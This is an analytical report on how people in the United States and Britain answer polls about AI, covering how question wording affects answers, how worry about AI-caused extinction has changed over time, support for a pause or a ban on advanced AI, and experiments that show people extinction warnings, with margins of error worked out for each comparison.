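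*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compared support for different features of regulation in several countries. People in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and Britain preferred international regulation to national regulation. Chinese respondents preferred national regulation, and Americans had no clear preference. Describing a ban as international might therefore increase support for it in Britain but not in the United States. People who saw AI as riskier also had a stronger preference for safety over innovation, but this is only a correlation, because researchers can't randomly assign beliefs about risk.

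Other polls included a phrase that might affect answers but had no comparison group without it. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports on a Change Research survey of 2,702 registered voters in April 2026. A majority preferred stricter AI rules even if China might take the lead. This shows that a majority can support stricter rules when the question mentions China, but not how much the mention reduced support. Measuring that would have required asking a random half of the voters about stricter rules without mentioning China.

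Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025) reports that 67% of 1,509 adults favoured a pause on developing AI that does most tasks better than people, lasting until regulation was stronger. Another 16% opposed it, and 17% were not sure. The question opened with the statement that "some experts" had proposed the pause and didn't mention any experts who disagreed. Without that statement, support might have been lower or much the same.

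### YouGov's test of the pause question

YouGov ran a split-sample test on this kind of question two years earlier. Critics had complained that its first poll presented only the technology leaders' side, so YouGov randomly assigned people in the second poll to one of three versions.

| Version, April 2023 | Support a six-month pause | Oppose | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| No background or arguments | 57% | 22% | 21% |
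| The letter and its warning of "profound risks" | 61% | 19% | 20% |
| The letter, plus critics who said it overstated the risks and threatened valuable research | 60% | 20% | 20% |

(Rethink Priorities gives the first figure as 58%. The last column is what remains after subtracting support and opposition from 100%.)

The supporters' case raised support by 4 points, and adding the critics' reply lowered it by 1. YouGov concluded that wording seemed to have little effect, "at least for the wording tested". With about 333 people in each group, however, the margin of error on the difference between the first two versions is

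1.96 × √(0.57 × 0.43 ÷ 333 + 0.61 × 0.39 ÷ 333),

or about 7.5 points, and weighting would make it larger. The true effect of the supporters' case could have been anything from a fall of 3.5 points to a rise of 11.5. The test makes a very large effect unlikely but can't distinguish a modest effect from none. For a 4-point difference to reach the edge of the margin, YouGov would have needed about 1,160 people per version, or roughly 3,500 in all.

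All three versions also proposed the same fairly mild policy, a six-month pause on "some kinds" of development. Respondents may have found this reasonable without hearing any arguments. A permanent ban is stricter, so arguments for and against it might have more influence.

### The 2018 experiments

The Centre for the Governance of AI, then based at Oxford, ran several wording experiments on 2,000 Americans in 2018. Its *General attitudes toward AI* describes one that adapted a question from a European survey. People said how far they agreed that "AI", "AI and robots" or "robots", depending on their group, require careful management.

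The choice of term made little difference to average agreement, which was 1.49 for "AI", 1.46 for "AI and robots" and 1.40 for "robots" on a scale that seems to run from −2 (total disagreement) to 2 (total agreement). Centre for the Governance of AI's *Appendix C* gives a p-value of 0.146, which means that differences at least this large would occur about 15% of the time if the term had no effect.

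But this statement was so easy to accept that agreement had little room to rise. In the centre's comparison with Europe, 82% of Americans agreed that AI and robots need careful management and 6% disagreed. The result doesn't show that pollsters could replace "AI" with "superintelligence" in a question about a ban and get the same answers.

People did distinguish between terms when the question gave them a reason to. In another experiment, the centre asked which of ten applications, including Google Search and driverless cars, used AI, automation, machine learning or robotics. The choice of term changed the answers for nine of the ten applications.

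The same survey asked people about developing AI and about developing high-level machine intelligence. On a five-point scale, average support was 0.24 points lower for the more advanced technology, with a margin of error of 0.04. Of these results, this is the closest to a test of AI against superintelligence. Everyone rated both technologies, so it wasn't a split-sample test, and some people may have adjusted their second answer to contrast with the first.

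The centre also tested whether a time limit affects predictions about jobs. It asked whether AI and automation would create or destroy more jobs, either with no time limit or within 10, 20 or 50 years, and found no significant difference. The 2023 polls on extinction had suggested that a time limit matters a great deal, but the questions with and without one came from different surveys. A time limit may also matter less for job losses, which people can easily imagine happening soon.

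Unlike in YouGov's pause test, an argument did change answers in a fourth experiment, about competition with China. Centre for the Governance of AI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* reports that a message about the risks of an arms race reduced agreement that the United States should invest more in military AI by 27%. A nationalist message and one about common humanity had little effect. To change answers, an argument may need to give people a reason they haven't already considered.

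### Larger gaps, without randomisation

Support varies most when the policy or the format of the question changes, but most of these comparisons are between separate polls. For instance, Ipsos found in 2023 that 44% supported a temporary government ban on the use of AI in the United States until people understood it better.

| Comparison | What changed | Result | Randomised? |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 2023 | Arguments added to the same pause question | 57%, 61% and 60% support | Yes |
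| Centre for the Governance of AI, 2018 | "AI", "AI and robots" or "robots" | Averages of 1.49, 1.46 and 1.40 | Yes |
| YouGov and Rethink Priorities, 2023 | Description of the letter, answer options and sample | 60% and 51% support | No |
| YouGov and Ipsos, 2023 | Six-month pause on some development, or temporary government ban on use | 57% and 44% support | No |
| AI Policy Institute, January 2025 | Ban against no regulation, or ban against safety rules | 48% and 20% chose the ban | No, but the same survey |

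Rethink Priorities tried to make its question more neutral than YouGov's. The question said that "some" technology leaders had signed the letter, without mentioning that there were more than 1,000, and gave the view of "other technology leaders" who disagreed. The poll found 51% support and 25% opposition, while 20% were neutral and 4% didn't know. The neutral option doesn't seem to explain the lower support, since 76% of Rethink Priorities' respondents took a side, almost as many as the 80% who did so in YouGov's two-sided version. Among those who took a side, 67% supported the pause in Rethink Priorities' poll and 75% in YouGov's. Differences in wording, samples or methods of adjustment may explain this gap.

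The Ipsos question described a much more demanding policy. A ban on *using* AI would take away tools that people already had, whereas a pause on some development would not. The ban also involved the government and had no fixed end. Someone could consistently support the pause and oppose the ban, so part of the 13-point gap is probably a sensible response to a different proposal rather than a distortion caused by wording.

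The AI Policy Institute's comparison is stronger because both results came from one survey, which rules out differences in date or sampling. A split-sample test would also have ruled out any effect of answering one question on the answer to the next. Even so, the 28-point gap is far larger than the effect of arguments in YouGov's test.

Two separate polls differed even more. Monmouth described AI as "computers that can think for themselves" and found that 9% expected more good than harm from it. Two or three months later, Rethink Priorities asked a similar question and found 48%. Rethink Priorities suggested that Monmouth's description might have made people think of hostile machines, but it couldn't be sure because its own poll also offered more answer options and used a different sample. A split-sample test could check whether the description affected the answers.

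There is less evidence on agree-or-disagree questions. YouGov (2026) found that only 22% agreed with Yudkowsky's statement that everyone on Earth will die if anyone builds superintelligence, while 50% disagreed, so acquiescence (the tendency to agree with any statement) is not overwhelming. A forced choice might still have produced a lower figure than 22%.

### Do people have opinions about this at all?

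Some sceptics think that these polls mostly record opinions that people make up on the spot. The political scientist John Zaller developed a general version of this view in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), arguing that most people hold partly conflicting ideas about an issue and answer according to whichever come to mind at that moment. A question that mentions extinction would therefore bring different ideas to mind than one that mentions medicine.

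Early in YouGov's second April 2023 poll, 43% of respondents said they were at least somewhat concerned about the end of the human race. Later, 66% said they were concerned about nuclear weapons causing it. So at least 23% said they were not concerned about humanity ending, then said they were concerned about one way it could end. YouGov compared this to the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a specific event to be more likely than a general one that includes it. Naming a cause probably made the danger easier to imagine.

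Numerical estimates can be even less stable. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked college graduates for the percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, the median answer was 2%. In a follow-up survey, it asked people from the same sample for a "1-in-X" chance, after giving examples such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning. The median fell to 1 in 30 million, 600,000 times lower. The examples, rather than the format alone, may have lowered the answers, but people with firm estimates would not have changed them so much.

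Second Raven found signs of the same thing when an AI interviewer asked people what they had been thinking about. Among those who considered only AI's effects on individuals, 62% said the benefits outweighed the drawbacks and 10% disagreed. Among the 36% who also considered society, 31% agreed and 39% disagreed. People who already distrust AI may be more likely to think about society, so these results don't show that what people had in mind "entirely" determined their answers, as Second Raven claimed. Still, a question that directs attention to society could well produce more negative answers.

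Opinions formed during an interview can still show which way people lean. In 2023, more people supported a pause than opposed it in every version of the question YouGov asked and in Rethink Priorities' poll, although the wording and samples differed. YouGov also found that 46% were concerned about AI ending the human race in both of its April polls, even though it had moved the questions that might have alarmed people. Such consistent results would be very unlikely if people had answered at random.

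Rethink Priorities also found more support for a pause among people who worried about AI, expected it to do harm or thought extinction within 50 years more likely. People who expected more good than harm were especially likely to oppose the pause. This suggests that respondents drew on a general attitude to AI, even if they had never thought about a pause. The pattern is weaker evidence that they held a considered view on extinction, because a general dislike of AI could also produce it.

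People can have an opinion on a subject and still answer differently depending on how a question is worded. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) describes a survey of AI researchers, who presumably have views about AI. Each researcher got one of three questions about extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power. One asked about future AI advances in general, another about human inability to control advanced AI, and the third about the next 100 years. Across these and a broader question about AI's long-term effects, the share who gave such an outcome at least a 10% chance ranged from 38% to 51%.

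Part of the disagreement is about what counts as an opinion. Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025), in *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, note that researchers have no consensus on this after almost a century of study, and that what people think about something differs from how they feel and act. Most answers about superintelligence probably don't qualify if an opinion has to be a settled judgement that affects how someone votes, but many do if it is a tendency to react in a certain way when the subject comes up. The second meaning matters to a politician deciding whether to propose a ban, because voters would then hear about it. They would also hear opponents' arguments, as respondents did in the Maryland survey on AI regulation, but most ban polls have not included such arguments.

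Jerusalem Demsas, the editor of *The Argument*, told Jain in June 2026 that public opinion on AI was forming "in real time" and that nothing about it was stable. Pollsters could test this by asking the same people the same question again after a few months. If many of them switched sides but the overall percentage stayed the same, the majority would look steady but consist largely of people without a settled view.

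## Repeated surveys and whether opinion moved

The Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,330 members of a probability panel in February and March 2026, and 1,241 of them again in June and July. Both times it asked whether AI's impact on the United States over the next ten years would be positive or negative. The correlation between people's first and second answers was 0.64, where 1 would mean the first answer predicted the second perfectly and 0 would mean it didn't help predict the second at all. The correlation for how often people said they used AI was 0.66, so their opinions were about as steady as their reports of their own habits. Demsas's remark that nothing about public opinion on AI is stable therefore looks too strong. But the center did not ask about extinction or a ban, and views on those may be less settled.

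Many people did change their minds on a more concrete subject: opposition to new data centres in respondents' own area rose from 49% to 61% in those four months. The share expecting AI's impact to be negative fell by 2.4 points, from 41.9% to 39.5%, but the margin of error on that change was 4.8 points, so it could easily have been chance. The margin shrank to 3.7 points when the center looked only at people who had answered twice, because comparing the same people's answers removes much of the random variation in who is sampled.

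Most pollsters draw a new sample each time, so they need a large change or a long series to show that opinion has moved. They also need to ask the same question each time. Most of the 2025 figures on extinction risk come from differently worded questions, so they can't be compared with one another. Our World in Data notes that long-run, comparable data on opinion about AI are rare because most surveys cover a single point in time.

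### Worry about extinction

YouGov has the longest American series on extinction worry. It asks people how concerned they are, if at all, that AI will bring about "the end of the human race on Earth". The wording hasn't changed since 2023, except that YouGov now spells out "artificial intelligence" before the abbreviation. YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023) gives the first result, and its *AI* (2026) gives the spring 2026 result.

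| Interviews | Sample | Very or somewhat concerned | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 20,810 adults | 46% | about ±1 |
| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 adults | 43% | about ±3 |
| 14–18 March 2024 | 1,073 adult citizens | 39% | ±3.9 |
| 27 November–3 December 2024 | 1,110 adult citizens | 36% | about ±4 |
| 5–7 March 2025 | 1,132 adult citizens | 37% | ±4 |
| 27–30 June 2025 | 1,112 adult citizens | 43% | about ±4 |
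| 31 March–2 April 2026 | 1,099 adult citizens | 45% | ±3.8 |

(The margins for 2023 assume weights as uneven as those in YouGov's March 2025 survey.)

Worry fell by 10 points between April 2023 and the end of 2024. The margin of error on that change is √(1² + 4²), or about 4 points, so the fall was almost certainly real. The switch from all adults to adult citizens can't explain it, because YouGov also found worry at 46% in its second April 2023 poll, which covered only citizens.

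The rise in 2025 is less certain. Worry rose by 6 points between March and June, and the margin of error on the change is about 5.7 points. If opinion had not moved, two such surveys would differ by 6 points or more about 4% of the time. Rounding adds some doubt, since the published figures are 37% and 43% but the unrounded rise could be anywhere from 5 to 7 points, and a 5-point rise would fall within the margin. YouGov also compared its March and June results on many other questions, which makes it more likely that at least one change would exceed the margin by chance.

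The spring 2026 result makes it less likely that the June figure was a fluke. If it had been, the next survey would probably have come out close to 37% again, but YouGov found 45%. The average for late 2024 and March 2025 is 36.5%, and the average for June 2025 and spring 2026 is 44%. The difference is 7.5 points, with a margin of error of about 4 points. This test slightly overstates the evidence for a change, because it splits the series at the point where the numbers jump. Still, more Americans were probably worried about extinction after the middle of 2025 than at the start of the year.

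Respondents were no more worried in 2025 or 2026 than in April 2023. Worry was 3 points lower in June 2025 and 1 point lower in spring 2026, and both gaps are small enough to be due to chance. The series shows a decline followed by a recovery. The share who were *very* concerned moved even less, from 19% in April 2023 to 15% in March 2024, 16% in June 2025 and 18% in spring 2026.

The share of people who were not sure rose from 13% in April 2023 to 16% in March 2024 and 18% in spring 2026. Among people who gave an opinion, concern still dipped and then recovered, from 53% in April 2023 to 47% in March 2024 and 54% in spring 2026.

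The wording of the extinction question stayed the same, but the questions before it changed. In March 2024 YouGov asked about extinction just after asking whether AI would become more intelligent than people. In March 2025 and spring 2026 respondents had first rated a series of possible harms (in spring 2026, each person rated ten drawn at random from a list of fifteen). Rating them does not seem to have raised worry by much, since the March 2025 figure was slightly lower than the one from a year earlier. In spring 2026, however, YouGov also asked about AI content that encourages self-harm and about military decisions to use deadly force, directly before the extinction question. These questions may have made a few people more pessimistic.

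A YouGov survey of 2,177 adult citizens between 18 February and 1 March 2026 found that 41% of Americans were concerned that "a technology" would cause the end of the human race. This result isn't part of the series because the question wasn't specifically about AI, and respondents could have been thinking of nuclear weapons or engineered viruses. Treating the 41% as an AI figure would suggest that worry had dipped after June 2025 and then recovered within weeks.

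Worry about "a technology" was 4 points lower than the AI figure a month later, though it should be at least as common because AI is one technology among many. The gap is within the margin of error, but it also fits the pattern YouGov noticed in 2023, when naming a particular cause seemed to raise concern.

The series has no reading between the end of June 2025 and the end of March 2026, so it can't show whether worry jumped and then faded after *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and the Statement on Superintelligence appeared in autumn 2025. It shows only that worry was about as common the following spring as it had been before either appeared.

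Worry may have risen since the spring. In September 2026, 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives told YouGov they were concerned about AI ending humanity. If moderates fell in between, the share of all Americans who were concerned was probably above the spring's 45%.

Belief that AI will surpass people in intelligence has not risen along with worry. In March 2024, 58% told YouGov that AI was already more intelligent than people or was very or somewhat likely to become so, compared with 54% in spring 2026. The 4-point fall could be due to chance, but the polls would probably have shown a sizable increase.

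### Choosing AI from a list of threats

Since 2016, YouGov has asked Britons to pick the three most likely causes of human extinction from a list. The share who picked robots or AI was 5% in 2016, 7% in February 2022 and 17% by the middle of 2023, according to YouGov (2023). If each survey had about 1,000 respondents, the margin of error on the last change would be around 3 points before weighting, so the 10-point rise would be far too large to be due to chance. AI was the only cause on the list whose share rose over those 15 months. ChatGPT was released during that period, and prominent researchers compared the risk from AI to pandemics and nuclear war.

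The share of Britons who wanted the government to make realistic contingency plans for threats from robots and AI also rose, from 27% in 2016 to 44% in 2022 and 64% in 2023. But YouGov found no increase in the share who thought an extinction event likely in their lifetime, which stayed between 9% and 11%. People seem to rank AI higher among possible dangers than they used to, without having become more pessimistic about humanity's prospects.

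People's choices from the list shift with the news. In January 2022, 43% of Britons chose nuclear war. After Russia invaded Ukraine, YouGov found that this had risen to 61%, while the figures for the other causes hardly changed. By mid-2023 the nuclear war figure had fallen to 55%. A jump on this question may therefore reflect recent headlines, and part of it can fade within a year or so.

Answers to another British question barely changed during 2023. In the spring, 17% said that when they heard about AI, they thought first of its risk to humanity's survival. YouGov's *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic* put the figure at 18% in the week of that autumn's AI Safety Summit, when the media were again full of warnings. In both surveys, about half thought first of everyday effects, such as those on jobs.

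Neither British series shows whether opinion moved during 2025. British Religion in Numbers' *Likelihood of various human extinction events* (2025), an entry in a catalogue of surveys, records that YouGov questioned 2,225 British adults about human extinction events on 20–21 January 2025. The entry gives no figure for AI. Even if the survey repeated the pick-list, it could serve only as a starting point because it took place before the year's campaigns.

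The American pick-list has the opposite problem because both YouGov's August 2025 survey, in which 16% chose AI, and the polling that used the same list that autumn came after *AI 2027* had appeared. Measuring a trend would require an American figure from before April 2025. The British 17% from 2023 can't serve as that baseline, because the two countries may have differed all along.

### Naming AI without a prompt

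The Existential Risk Observatory, an organisation interested in public awareness of threats to humanity, asks Americans to name three events, in order of probability, that they believe "could potentially cause human extinction within the next 100 years". It doesn't give them a list to choose from. It counts anyone who mentions AI, robots or computers as aware of the risk from AI, but not someone who writes only "technology".

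Otto, who reported the results for the Observatory, gives figures from four surveys. For each one, the Observatory used the online platform Prolific to survey 300 adults who lived in the United States and were fluent in English.

| Survey | Named AI | Change | Margin on the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7% | | |
| April 2023 | 12% | +5 | 4.7 |
| April 2024 | 15% | +3 | 5.5 |
| Late 2025 | 24% | +9 | 6.3 |

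The increase over the whole period is 17 points, about three times its margin of error. About 21 of the 300 respondents named AI in the first survey and 72 in the last. The rise after April 2024 also exceeds its margin of error, but the surveys don't show when in those roughly 18 months it happened, and it could have been before 2025.

These margins account only for sampling error, and Prolific users are not a random sample of Americans. They volunteer for paid online studies, so they may hear more about AI than other people. The mix of users may also have changed in three years. A sample of 300 Prolific users is better evidence of a large change among those users than of the level of awareness nationally. Some respondents in 2025 may have asked a chatbot for an answer, which would have been rare in December 2022.

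The question also measures something narrower than "awareness", since people name AI only if they both think of it and consider it a leading threat. Someone who has read a great deal about AI risk and rejects the argument would count as unaware, and so would someone who takes the risk seriously but ranks three other dangers higher. Because nothing prompts people to mention AI, their answers are a closer measure of salience than YouGov's.

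Otto calls the approach "a rough measurement method", says that some participants did not take the questions seriously and that some answers were contradictory, and does not consider the 24% very meaningful by itself. He still concludes that awareness is "robustly rising" among the general public. The four surveys support a rise among people on Prolific, but samples from one platform are not enough to justify "robustly" or "general public". He also thinks that majority support for regulation aimed specifically at extinction risk is still unlikely.

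Between the spring of 2023 and the spring of 2024, worry in the YouGov series fell by 7 points, while the share naming AI in the Observatory's survey rose by 3 points, a change too small to be sure of. By 2025, both had risen from their 2024 levels. The early results are compatible, since more people may have come to think of AI when asked about extinction even as the initial alarm about ChatGPT wore off among those asked about AI directly.

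### Unease about AI in general

Several pollsters have also tracked whether people feel negatively about AI in general. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports Pew's survey series on how people feel about the growing use of AI in daily life. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports an annual survey with Bentley University, and Quinnipiac University (2026) repeated many of its April 2025 questions.

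| Pollster and answer | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew: more concerned than excited | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |
| Gallup: AI does more harm than good | 40% | | 31% | 39% |
| Quinnipiac: more harm than good in daily life | | | 44% (April) | 55% (March) |
| YouGov: effects on society will be negative | | 42% (March), 34% (Nov–Dec) | 40% (March), 41% (April), 47% (June), 45% (August) | 46% (March–April) |

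Concern in Pew's series was 37% in 2021 and 38% in 2022, then jumped to 52% in 2023 and has stayed within two points of that since. The margin of error on the change between the 2025 and 2026 surveys is about 2 points even before correcting for weighting, so the rise from 50% to 52% could well be chance.

The overall share of adults more concerned than excited was steady, but there were large changes by age. Among adults under 30, the share rose from 39% in 2024 to 47% in 2025 and 55% in 2026, which McClain and Park note was the first year it reached a majority. Among people aged 50 to 64, it fell from 56% to 52% and then 47%. If only 400 people under 30 had answered each survey, the margin of error on a change would be about 7 points before weighting, well below the 16-point rise since 2024.

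Gallup found a similar change among young adults. The share of those under 30 who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 27% in 2024 to 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026. Among the public as a whole, opinion of AI was more favorable in 2025 than in 2023, but then returned almost to its 2023 level. Trust in businesses to use AI responsibly also rose until 2025, when 31% had at least some trust, then slipped to 27% in 2026, still above its 2023 and 2024 levels.

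Opinion of AI worsened most in Quinnipiac's polls. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share of respondents expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose by 11 points. The margin of error on that change is about 3.6 points before weighting and perhaps 5 after. The share expecting more harm than good in education rose from 54% to 64%, and the share who thought AI would reduce job opportunities rose from 56% to 70%. The share who said the people leading AI development did not represent their interests rose from 37% to 47%.

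Part of the increase came from people making up their minds. In April 2025, 18% gave no answer to the question about daily life, compared with 11% the following March. Among those who did answer, the share expecting more harm rose from 54% to 62%, an increase of 8 points instead of the 11 among all respondents. The share expecting more good fell from 38% to 34%.

YouGov's question about AI's effects on society was the one asked most often in 2025. The share expecting negative effects rose from 34% in December 2024 to 47% in June 2025, more than twice the margin of error for the change, and then levelled off. YouGov described this as a steady increase, which is fair if the series begins in December 2024. But the share had been 42% in March 2024, so it fell during that year before rising again.

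The size of the change therefore depends on the starting point. The negative share has risen by 12 points since the end of 2024, but by only 4 since March 2024, which is within the margin of error. Negative answers led positive ones by 15 points in both March 2024 and spring 2026, while positive answers led by one point at the end of 2024.

The low level of worry about extinction at the end of 2024 was probably not due to a faulty survey, because worry was also low in the next survey, in March 2025, which had a different sample. In the 2024 poll, YouGov also asked about the effects AI had already had on society, and 28% called them negative. That figure had been 36% in March 2024, and YouGov found 43% in early 2026, apparently with the same question. The low 28% is weaker evidence that the survey was sound, since an unusually optimistic sample could have lowered both results.

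### Why the series disagree

Pew found almost no change from 2024 to 2026, while Quinnipiac found an 11-point rise in less than a year. The pollsters use different methods. Quinnipiac interviews people by telephone, Pew recruits its panellists at random and surveys them mostly online, and YouGov surveys volunteers online. These methods could affect the results if, for instance, some people are less willing to express a fear to an interviewer than online. But such an effect should be about the same in every survey in a series, so it mostly cancels out when measuring change between them. Differences in method can therefore explain why pollsters report different levels more easily than why they report different trends.

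A change of method in the middle of a series is a bigger problem. Between March and November 2024, YouGov added the 2024 presidential vote to its weighting and changed its targets for party membership, from 33% to 31% for Democrats and from 31% to 32% for Republicans. The new party targets can't account for the drop from 42% to 34%, because the groups give such similar answers. In August 2025, 43% of Democrats, 45% of Republicans and 47% of independents told YouGov that AI's effects on society would be negative, so the new targets would change the total by less than a tenth of a point.

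Wording explains more. Pew asks how people feel, while Quinnipiac, Gallup and YouGov ask what AI does or will do. YouGov has asked the same respondents both kinds of question, so the answers can be compared without differences in mode, sample or date. In one question, respondents can choose any number of words for how they feel about advances in AI, including "concerned".

| YouGov survey | Feel "concerned" | Expect negative effects on society |
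|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | 49% | 42% |
| November–December 2024 | 46% | 34% |
| March 2025 | 47% | 40% |
| March–April 2026 | 47% | 46% |

The feeling stayed within 3 points, much as it did in Pew's surveys, while the expectation moved by up to 12. "Cautious", the most popular word on the list, was even steadier, at 53% or 54% every time. Pew's flat results and YouGov's rise can therefore both be accurate. Perhaps many people have been uneasy about AI since 2023 and have changed their minds mainly about how it will turn out.

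A middle option can also hide changes in opinion. In 2026, 37% of Pew's respondents said they were equally concerned and excited, and 52% of Gallup's said AI did equal amounts of harm and good. Someone who goes from slightly hopeful to slightly worried can choose the middle answer both times. Quinnipiac offers only "more good" or "more harm", so the same person would change their answer and add to the trend. This can't be the whole explanation, because Gallup's figure rose by 8 points from 2025 to 2026 despite its popular middle option.

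Timing accounts for some of the rest, because Pew and Gallup publish only one reading a year on these questions and can miss a dip or a peak that lasts a few months. If YouGov had asked about society only each spring, its results would have been 42%, 40% and 46%, missing the low point of late 2024. Quinnipiac's two polls can't show whether opinion worsened gradually over the year or all at once.

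Chance makes some of the disagreements between pollsters look larger than they are. From April 2025 to spring 2026, the negative share rose by 5 points in YouGov's surveys and by 11 in Quinnipiac's. Each change has a margin of error of about 5 points, which puts the margin on the 6-point gap between them at around 7, so the two pollsters may have been measuring the same shift. Pew's samples are much larger, and the difference between its 2-point rise and Quinnipiac's 11-point rise is too big to explain by chance.

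The worsening paused for part of 2026. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found no significant change in expectations of AI's impact between winter and summer, and the share of Quinnipiac respondents who saw AI as harmful in daily life was similar in March (55%) and September (53%).

### Support for a ban or a pause

None of the surveys described here put an identically worded question about banning or pausing advanced AI to the same kind of sample both before and after the campaigns of 2025, so they cannot show whether support for prohibition rose that year. The Future of Life Institute's 64% comes from a single survey in the autumn. The Sentience Institute's 63% comes from a 2023 survey with a different definition and sample, so the similarity of the two figures is not evidence that opinion stayed the same.

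The closest thing to a repeated survey is a pair of AI Policy Institute polls from January 2025 and June 2026, although the institute changed both the wording and the population between them. Support for a ban over no regulation rose by 15 points, but fewer people were unsure in 2026. Among people who made a choice, support rose from 73% to 79%. When the alternative was mandatory safety rules, support for the ban among those who chose went from 26% to 24%. Even if the survey changes made no difference, the results would show that more people had made up their minds, with no sign of a shift toward preferring a ban to strict rules.

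Pause questions are no better for judging whether opinion moved. In April 2023, two YouGov polls with the same wording, taken only days apart, differed by 8 points. A difference between any two polls on the subject is therefore weak evidence of a change in opinion, particularly if they are a year or more apart.

A question about moral objections to AI would be a looser substitute. Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. public attitudes on artificial intelligence*, surveyed 2,519 adults between 7 and 16 October 2025 and found that about 27% agreed it was wrong to create AI regardless of the benefits. The interviews ended a few days before the Statement on Superintelligence came out. Eom and colleagues describe the general trends as similar to those in an earlier University of Wisconsin–Madison survey, conducted for a 2022 report, but give no earlier figure for this question. Repeating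 the question in the same words would at least show whether outright rejection of AI is growing.

Polls on regulation can be compared over time. YouGov found that 67% wanted more regulation of AI in March 2024, 68% at the end of that year, and 75% by spring 2026. The share wanting AI to be *much* more regulated fluctuated more, falling from 41% to 34% and then rising to 48%. The 7-point rise since March 2024 is larger than the margin of error on the change, which is about 5.5 points. Demand for much stricter regulation has therefore probably passed its earlier level, whereas expectations of harm to society have only returned to theirs.

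Quinnipiac's question about whether the government was doing enough to regulate AI provides weaker evidence in the same direction. Among people who gave an answer, the share saying "no" rose from 82% in April 2025 to 85% in March 2026. That share had little room to grow, and it could be about the same whether many people in the majority had come to want a ban or none had.

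## Experiments that show people extinction warnings

Repeated surveys can show that worry about extinction rose in 2025, but not why. Researchers can test one possible cause by randomly assigning people to see a warning or not. The largest tests of this kind described here took place in 2024, before the 2025 campaigns. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three of them, with 10,800 participants in all.

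### Five headlines about catastrophe

Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the common complaint that extinction warnings distract people from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. They recruited participants through Prolific and balanced each sample for ideology and gender. One group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about existential risks. A second group read five about immediate harms, a third read five about benefits, and a control group read nothing. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the texts would differ in content but not in tone.

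Participants then rated how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" each kind of outcome (which Hoes and Gilardi call capability), how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how significant it would be if it happened. The table shows the difference in ratings between people who read the existential headlines and the control group. Results in bold remained statistically significant after a correction for the number of hypotheses tested.

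| Rating (scale) | Study 1, February 2024: 3,000 Americans | Study 2, May 2024: 1,500 Americans, 1,500 Britons | Study 3, June 2024: 4,800 Americans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, existential risks (1–5) | **+0.28** | | **+0.25** |
| Capability, existential risks (1–10) | | | +0.31 |
| Capability, immediate harms (1–5) | **+0.18** | | +0.12 |
| Capability, immediate harms (1–10) | | | +0.14 |
| Impact of immediate harms (1–10) | | −0.42 | +0.11 |
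| Likelihood of immediate harms (1–10) | | +0.36 | +0.07 |

The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses. At the usual 5% threshold, three or four would appear to be supported by chance even if the headlines had no effect.

The headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale, as if a quarter of participants had moved up one step and the rest hadn't moved. But a person can decide that AI is capable of something without becoming more worried about it. After the first study, Hoes and Gilardi realised that the question might mix up likelihood and impact, so they added separate questions about each.

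The best evidence for distraction is the fall of 0.42 in Study 2, which narrowly missed significance after correction and did not reappear in the larger Study 3. The figures for Study 3 imply a standard error of about 0.15 points, so a true fall of more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale is unlikely. Participants in every group also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones. This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make individuals care less about present harms. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that it leaves open whether such warnings affect what institutions fund or regulate.

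Hoes and Gilardi also asked some participants about AI governance and invited some to sign a petition for responsible AI, but their article focuses on distraction. Its main results are therefore about people's beliefs about risk, which can change without affecting their support for a ban.

### Asking the same people before and after

The Existential Risk Observatory had tried a simpler method in 2023. *Paper Summary* describes how it asked American and Dutch participants about extinction, showed them a video or an article, and asked again. The Observatory ran ten surveys of 50 people each. The material included a CNN report of Stephen Hawking's warning, a compilation of Elon Musk's warnings and a video by the YouTuber PewDiePie called "WE ARE ALL GOING TO D1E". Participants' average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction rose from 13.5% to 20.3%.

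The study had no control group, so its method could explain part of the rise. People who watch a video about AI killing everyone and are then asked the same question again can easily guess which answer the researchers expect. *AI X-risk in the News*, the Existential Risk Observatory's follow-up with more news items, added a 0-to-10 scale of concern and found rises of 0.7 to 1.5 points, depending on the outlet. Neither study measured how long the rise lasted.

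Wilson relied even more on participants' own reports of how their views had changed. After reading a three-minute article explaining superintelligence, 52% said they had become moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI, and 56% said they had become moderately or much more supportive of federal regulation. These figures are hard to compare with the others, because people who have just read an argument may overstate how much it changed their minds.

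In March 2026, Nate Soares gave a short talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he co-wrote. He then spent about 50 minutes answering questions from the audience and the physicist Greg Kestin, who also raised counterarguments. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of 89 people who completed a survey both before and after the event. Respondents estimated the probability that AI would cause extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment if companies went largely unimpeded.

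| Previous familiarity with the subject | People | Gave a higher estimate | Gave a lower estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert (self-described) | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |
| Everyone | 89 | 33% | 7% | +6 points |

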